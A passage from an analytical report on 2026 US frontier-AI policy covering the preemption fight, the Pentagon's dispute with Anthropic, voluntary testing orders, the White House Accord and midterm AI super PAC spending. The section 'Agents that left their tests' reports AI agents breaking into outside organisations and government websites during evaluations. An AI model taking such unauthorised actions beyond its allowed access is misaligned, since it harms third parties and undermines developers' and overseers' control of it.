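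No court had ruled for the Justice Department's task force or accepted the Federal Trade Commission's theory. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. At that time, none of the 11 bills passed by the House Science Committee had reached the floor. On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still disagreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

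Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House from January. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of their caucus, would reject a federal limit on how strict state laws can be, and he is drafting a testing and audit bill that would set a federal minimum (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump wants a light national standard, so he could veto a strict bill that left stronger state laws in place. Democrats can block a bill that only cancelled those state laws.

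Purser told AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because the states had put pressure on Congress. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), called the scope and timing of any new law uncertain under divided government. Until Congress acts or a court intervenes, frontier developers have to comply with SB 53, prepare for New York's law to take effect in January, and arrange their first Illinois audits for 2028.

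## 2026: security incidents, government testing and the voluntary accord

While Congress argued over preemption in 2026, the Trump administration dealt with frontier developers through contracts, executive orders and voluntary agreements. It fought Anthropic in court over limits the company had placed on its product. Then a new model's hacking ability and a series of incidents in which AI agents reached external systems during testing gave officials reasons to act that years of advocacy had not provided.

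### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

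In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers whose products might compromise military systems. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way.

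The government had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

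On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. The ruling does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic said it might seek further review.

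The Pentagon has a serious argument that commanders cannot plan around a system that may refuse an order, and that elected governments, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how they use lawful weapons. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from another company. The designation went further by also covering other companies' work for the department, and Lin's finding suggests that officials wanted to punish Anthropic as well as replace it.

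Security officials directly attacked a developer's own safety limits, and the company lost military business as a result but kept the limits. This case can be explained without a theory about corporate lobbying. Other developers now know that they could lose military business too if they set limits stricter than the law.

### The order that Trump called off

By May the administration was worried about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws by itself. Officials considered requiring government review before developers could release such models, but dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald. They drafted an order for voluntary reviews instead. Developers could submit a model up to 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangerous capabilities and fix weak points before attackers found them, The Decoder reported.

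In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements between frontier developers and the institute's successor, CAISI. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft order as an extension of those agreements. The order would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, the lead in deciding which models were capable enough to be covered.

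The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. In calls that began the previous evening, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had warned Trump that reviews could slow AI development. Sacks reportedly added that a voluntary system could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Another reported fear was that a later administration could make the reviews compulsory (Fortune, 2026). Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

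This episode is one of the clearest examples of executives' influence on frontier AI policy. Officials had finished the text and sent out the invitations, and the president withdrew within hours of the calls. However, the accounts come from unnamed people, one of whom told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The callers may only have reminded him of what he already thought. OpenAI supported the order, according to a person who spoke to Semafor, so the callers did not represent the whole industry.

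The callers' victory lasted 12 days, until Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A comparison with the leaked draft shows that they had gained little. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so the calls cannot have produced that clause. The main known change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Even that change may be smaller than it looks, because in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days run until a developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public may get it later.

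There was also a practical reason to shorten the review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough staff to review models at that pace. They still thought the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, because without it, officials would get access to models through private arrangements with no settled rules.

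People on both sides of the argument invoked national security. Sacks worried about losing the race with China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the new models' risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign the order. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from the president's movement urged him to go further and make testing compulsory. Mythos seems to have prompted the order more than any of these people did, since officials drafted it in response to models of that kind.

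### A rulebook the public cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework.

The framework is known only through people familiar with the meeting and press reports, which Nolan (2026) brings together in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers may hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. During the review, a secure facility holds the model and the company limits its own employees' access.

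Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. That spares companies such as Meta a review when they release such models, but it leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some smaller developers feared that the exclusion would lead customers to prefer closed models, which would have an unofficial government endorsement.

Their fear is a version of Stigler's theory of capture, and a private meeting with a handful of large companies is a likely place for capture to happen. But some of the secrecy may have an innocent reason, because the order classified the cyber benchmarks, and publishing them could help attackers. That would not explain why the public cannot see the definitions or the list of trusted partners.

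People who usually disagree criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

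### Agents that left their tests

In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests, and by early August Meta had reported a similar case. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations, in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. It traced the actions to a few connected behaviours.

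More cases emerged in the autumn. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had got into an Australian government data portal. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a *New York Times* report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

These incidents weakened the argument, made by both Newsom and Lofgren, that California needed more evidence before regulating frontier models. That argument had helped to defeat earlier bills. None of the disclosed incidents came near SB 1047's definition of critical harm, but they showed that developers could lose control of agents during their own tests. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

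### Companies ask for rules and a slower pace

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for slower development. Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

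Musk's new position was a sharp change, since in May he had helped to stop even voluntary reviews. The incidents are the obvious explanation, though agreeing with an essay committed him to less than accepting an order would have. OpenAI could also benefit commercially from its request, because national rules might replace the state laws it had long wanted Congress to override. A coordinated slowdown would help companies that are already ahead, but it would also delay their products, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to go public.

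Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

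The Accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
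4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while their auditors examined very different things.

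Nobody can enforce the Accord as a law or a contract. Trump called it "morally binding". As with the voluntary commitments of 2023, the FTC might act on a broken public promise, but a company could avoid that risk by saying little. The table compares the Accord with what governance organisations had sought in state and federal bills.

| Request | In the Accord | In law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
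| Outside audits | Promised, with no common standard | Illinois, starting in 2028 |
| A published safety framework | Not among the four layers | California, with New York and Illinois to follow |
| Incident reports to the government | Not among the four layers | California, with New York and Illinois to follow |
| Official power to stop a dangerous model | No | No state. The FRONTIER Act would grant it |
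| Penalties | None | All three states |

The Accord has one advantage over a rule that applies only at release. It covers training, and the agents in the summer's incidents were still being tested. It also asks for outside audits two years before Illinois will require them. Otherwise it is much weaker than the state laws, which the same companies must obey anyway. It includes nothing sought by the governance organisations that want to prohibit superintelligence.

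Supporters of self-regulation can argue that the companies know their systems best and can change a test within days, while a law may take years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, accepts that self-regulation can work but argues that safety and public trust also require the government to take part. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's second layer, an internal team, is of little use if executives can ignore it, so the Accord depends heavily on the auditors and the board.

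Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The occasion must have been awkward for Amodei, because a court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of his company four days earlier. The administration was asking developers to regulate themselves while blacklisting one of them for a limit that the company had set itself.

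### A task force considers compulsory reports

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its report is due in 120 days, at about the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter covers whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, as well as the consequences of excessive regulation.

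Clayton's remarks sounded firmer than the Accord. On 17 October he said that a developer was responsible if its product hacked a website, and he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory reporting. His citing them is unusually direct evidence that an incident influenced an official's thinking, though he promised only to consider such a requirement.

Companies and their allies have a strong position in the process. Sacks is an outside participant, and the presidential science council he leads will study risks for the task force (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). Trump said the task force would also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Trahan objected that it had no authority from Congress, so this president or a later one could drop whatever it starts.

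### Talks with Beijing

Trump refused throughout the autumn to slow American developers down, and on the day of the Accord he vowed not to "stifle" AI. Yet on 25 September, after he met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House had announced a US–China dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the Chinese government kept the word "AI".

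These positions are compatible, because neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build. A hawk can support the channel on security grounds alone. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want a quick way to persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump felt free to talk because he was confident of America's lead. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. Whether the channel works will depend largely on those two details.

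Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its controls on remote access to chips. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

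The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the two governments put this commitment in writing, it would be broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also close to one of the two limits that Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to accept. The Pentagon may have objected more to a supplier insisting on human control of weapons than to human control itself.

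### Incidents, lobbying or the election?

The August testing framework came from an order that Trump signed in June, before the companies disclosed any of the summer's breaches, so it was a response to Mythos, not to the breaches. The Accord and the task force followed the disclosures, and the Accord's clause on unintended hacking addresses what had gone wrong. Without the incidents, Trump would probably not have gathered the companies to sign a safety document, since four months earlier he had called off a voluntary order because it might get in the way.

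Lobbying explains the mild response better, but not completely. Sacks and Zuckerberg, who had resisted a stronger federal role, did best on preference attainment, meaning that the outcome was closest to what they wanted. OpenAI had publicly asked for mandatory rules and Anthropic for a slower pace. Neither got what it asked for, though either may have wanted less in private. But Trump had disliked regulation all along, and he could have chosen a voluntary accord without anyone's advice.

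Advocates may have influenced the Accord's content. Governance organisations had been asking for outside audits and incident reports since SB 1047, so their proposals were already available to officials. But the Accord's four layers also resemble the way a public company checks its accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited that agency's approach to risk as a model. Officials could have borrowed the design from finance rather than from AI safety research.

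The election is the hardest influence to separate from the others. Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterms, when AI regulation already divided his supporters and a ceremony with six famous executives carried little political risk for him. The incidents also made AI a bigger political problem, so pressure from the incidents and from the election grew together. The task force's report, due three months after the vote, will be a better test of the election's influence. If Clayton still recommends compulsory incident reporting then, the election will be a poor explanation.

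## 2026: election spending on both sides and what it achieved

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation, mostly through two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future supports light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, supports stricter rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and each network claimed successes.

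### The model from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars from the cryptocurrency industry on the 2024 elections. As Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Fairshake built a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and to support allies and potential allies in both parties. Such a fund can influence legislators even before it is spent, because they know it might be used against them if they provoke its donors.

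The advertisements seldom mentioned crypto and instead attacked opponents on other subjects. Common Dreams calls these advertisements "pretextual" and gives the defeat of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, as an example. But Brown lost in a state that Trump won easily the same day, so Fairshake's spending may have contributed little even to its best-known victory.

In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, few people vote in it, and many of them know little about the candidates. A million dollars spent there therefore has much more effect than in a close Senate race.

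A year before the midterms, Weigel (2025) saw an important difference between the crypto and AI industries in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas anger about AI was growing quickly among voters of both parties. Fairshake itself did badly in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, it spent $166 million, including $64 million against Brown, who ran for the Senate again and won.

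### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future began in August 2025 under Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who had been Fairshake's spokesman. Its Democratic arm is called Think Big and its Republican arm American Mission. *Wired* reported in May 2026 that its nonprofit, Build American AI, was paying influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat.

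Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026)). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. In April the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million in all (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). It claimed $125 million for 2025, but its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly (HR NEWS, 2026).

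On its website, quoted in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, the network describes its purpose as promoting a "positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation". It supports candidates of both parties who favour a single national framework for AI. The White House largely agreed with that aim but was furious that the network had hired Vlasto and would help Democrats.

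Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First also has an arm for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. It says it represents voters worried about what AI will do to "kids, workers, consumers, and the American economy", as quoted in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. It wants frontier developers to disclose more, supports export controls on advanced chips, and opposes overriding state laws.

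Half of the $80 million that Public First Action has raised came from Anthropic, Scripps News reports. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used for elections, but this condition restricts less than it seems to, because money for the nonprofit's other work frees other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Although the network asks AI companies to be more open, the nonprofit does not have to name its donors, and in May *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted that the source of the super PACs' money was still undisclosed.

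Smaller groups joined in, including Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants more regulation and started in June 2026 to fight groups like Leading the Future. Meta set up two committees in 2025, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Democracy.News, a newsletter. Both work on state elections, so totals for congressional races exclude their spending.

### Advertisements about other subjects

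Leading the Future released its first two television advertisements in December 2025. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, one promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, as a "Trump Conservative" and did not mention AI. The ad said he supported technology investment in Texas "so we can defeat China". The other attacked Alex Bores, a New York candidate, over AI regulation, which it said would "crush innovation".

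Most later advertisements followed the Gober approach. In Illinois, Think Big praised two former members of Congress for voting for the Affordable Care Act. Public First's Democratic arm defended Bores by linking his opponents to immigration raids. Most advertising on both sides didn't mention AI, so a candidate's win is weak evidence of what voters thought of either network's policies.

### The New York primary

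Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in Manhattan for the seat of retiring Democrat Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him before the Democratic primary in June 2026. Public First says it spent $15 million supporting him, but Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives a total of $21.3 million for both sides, which would put Public First's share closer to $13 million.

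Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by about 35 percent to 39 percent. Leading the Future got the result it wanted while spending little more than half as much as Public First. This is its most prominent success, but there are good reasons to doubt that its spending decided the race.

Lasher had the support of Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. HR NEWS reports that a super PAC Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf. Including that money, outside groups spent about $18 million to stop Bores or elect Lasher, more than Public First spent on Bores.

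Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, though Leading the Future did not target him (WYSU, 2026). He campaigned on AI safety too. Voters who cared only about AI regulation had little reason to prefer either man, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. Leading the Future failed if it wanted to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Weigel wrote that he was far from the lead when Leading the Future targeted him, and that the attention boosted his campaign. It also brought him donors, because Public First would probably have spent less on a candidate nobody was attacking. Subtracting $8 million from one side therefore doesn't show what would have happened without Leading the Future.

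The network may have cared more about other politicians than about Bores. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, says the money was also a message to other candidates. Bores agreed that his opponents had tried to "make an example" of the race. But the race showed legislators that writing an AI safety bill could bring $15 million of support and national attention as well as $8 million of attacks.

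Deterrence is hard to detect, but the available evidence suggests it was limited. The same week, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his state Senate race after attacking super PAC money (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later. They had less to fear than Bores, because their bill would have overridden state laws like his, and Leading the Future had supported Obernolte in his primary.

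The race had a clearer effect on the network's donors. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation, according to a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

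### Where the money went

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42 percent of it on Bores's race. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it in competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million. CNBC's figure for the side that wants stronger safeguards, $6.9 million by 20 October, is higher probably because it covers more groups (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*).

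Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how much the public had turned against AI. Leading the Future itself says that money achieves more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape how that candidate approaches AI. That strategy is sensible, and the network might have followed it even if the public had not turned against AI. It still had just over $20 million after the election, so it did not stop spending for lack of money, though it may have been saving for 2028.

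The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where reports of the spending differ. Bloomberg says that Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives over $2 million, but only for American Mission. The most complete figure seems to be the $4.8 million in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which combines spending by American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to the network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, attributes the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future, which is hard to reconcile with the $2 million reported for American Mission. Bloomberg's lower figure may be an earlier count.

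Graham got 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

### The November results

Bloomberg counted the winners a few days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
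| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |
| Success rate | 85 percent, or 89 percent of the 46 called races | 59 percent |

These rates don't show that Leading the Future had more influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that neither network changed any result, and that candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning a safe seat and a 40 percent chance of winning a competitive one. A network that backed 40 candidates in safe seats and eight in competitive ones would expect about 41 winners. One that backed six in safe seats and 11 in competitive ones would expect about ten. The numbers of safe seats are invented, but they show how both networks could have got their actual results without influencing any race.

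Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI groups mostly backed incumbents, who usually win. Leading the Future's win rate also excludes its most expensive race, because the group opposed Bores rather than supporting his rival.

Candidates' party explains the results of the close races better than AI money does. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in those races lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each of two losing candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

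The networks also backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. Public First's Republican arm spent nearly $1.6 million during the primaries to help Scott Singer. Think Big spent $310,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who kept his seat. It is hard to tell whether the money affected even this race, because the year strongly favored Democrats.

Public First had some important wins. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco after Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI law, also won. Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million each against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and both lost.

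Public First did not always back the candidate who was toughest on the industry. In North Carolina it spent more than $1.6 million to defend Representative Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, against Nida Allam, who had promised to take on the AI lobby. The Nation (2026) described the two networks' rivalry as a contest between technology billionaires. Foushee has since promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal standards for AI, so Public First may have preferred an ally who already had influence.

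### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which *Fortune* reported in June. It had still risen in importance more than any other issue.

Opinion may have changed over the summer as AI agents broke into outside systems and protests against data centres spread. The questions also differed. People asked about one subject often say that it matters, but when they rank issues they have to weigh it against prices and health care. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it included people who worried mainly about their electricity bills.

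Other polls suggest that most Americans want regulation. In a CNN poll, 71 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*). CNBC found that 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32 percent wanted it to continue. In the same survey, 63 percent would oppose a data centre within ten miles of their home.

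Voters rejected data centres even more clearly, in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. This opposition only partly helps governance organisations. Someone who votes against a data centre because of noise or water use may have no opinion on whether frontier developers should have outside audits, and could be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere.

The argument that America must beat China does not seem to have helped Republicans. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". But she was explaining a heavy defeat that had several other causes. Voters can also want America to stay ahead of China and still oppose a data centre nearby.

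### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 and have promised many investigations. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology companies would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Lau and colleagues expect oversight to cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents, as well as Nvidia and the government's chip export decisions. Investigations are easier than legislation because committee chairs can issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement. Investigations could also expose letters and meeting records that are missing from the public record of many contests over AI rules.

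In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen members have joined. They want to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails or is compromised. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

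A select committee on AI might have more power, depending on what the House gave it. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined to rule one out. Some incoming committee chairs lobbied against the idea in November because it would take work from their own committees, according to *Semafor*. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A new committee could build expertise that Congress lacks. It would also let lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place, and existing committees might still insist on reviewing its bills.

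### Winning seats and changing votes

Some politicians backed by Leading the Future have already departed from its position. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's election for governor, and he then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat on whom it spent more than $1 million, wants "federal guardrails" for AI. Jimmy Panetta of California, on whom it spent nearly $600,000, stresses innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the network's position.

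Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. The group therefore does not need every legislator it supported. On that view, supporting safe candidates could be a good investment, even though it changes no results, if it buys access to people who will be in Congress for years. Before the primaries, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described the network's spending on Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, all solidly Republican states.

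No data yet exist on whether the money will change how legislators vote, because the new Congress has not met. Votes alone will not show whether it did, because both networks backed many candidates who already agreed with them. Researchers could learn more by checking whether members who were in Congress before 2026 and received support changed their positions on overriding state laws more than similar members who received none. That comparison would still miss legislators who changed position out of fear of the money before either network had spent anything.
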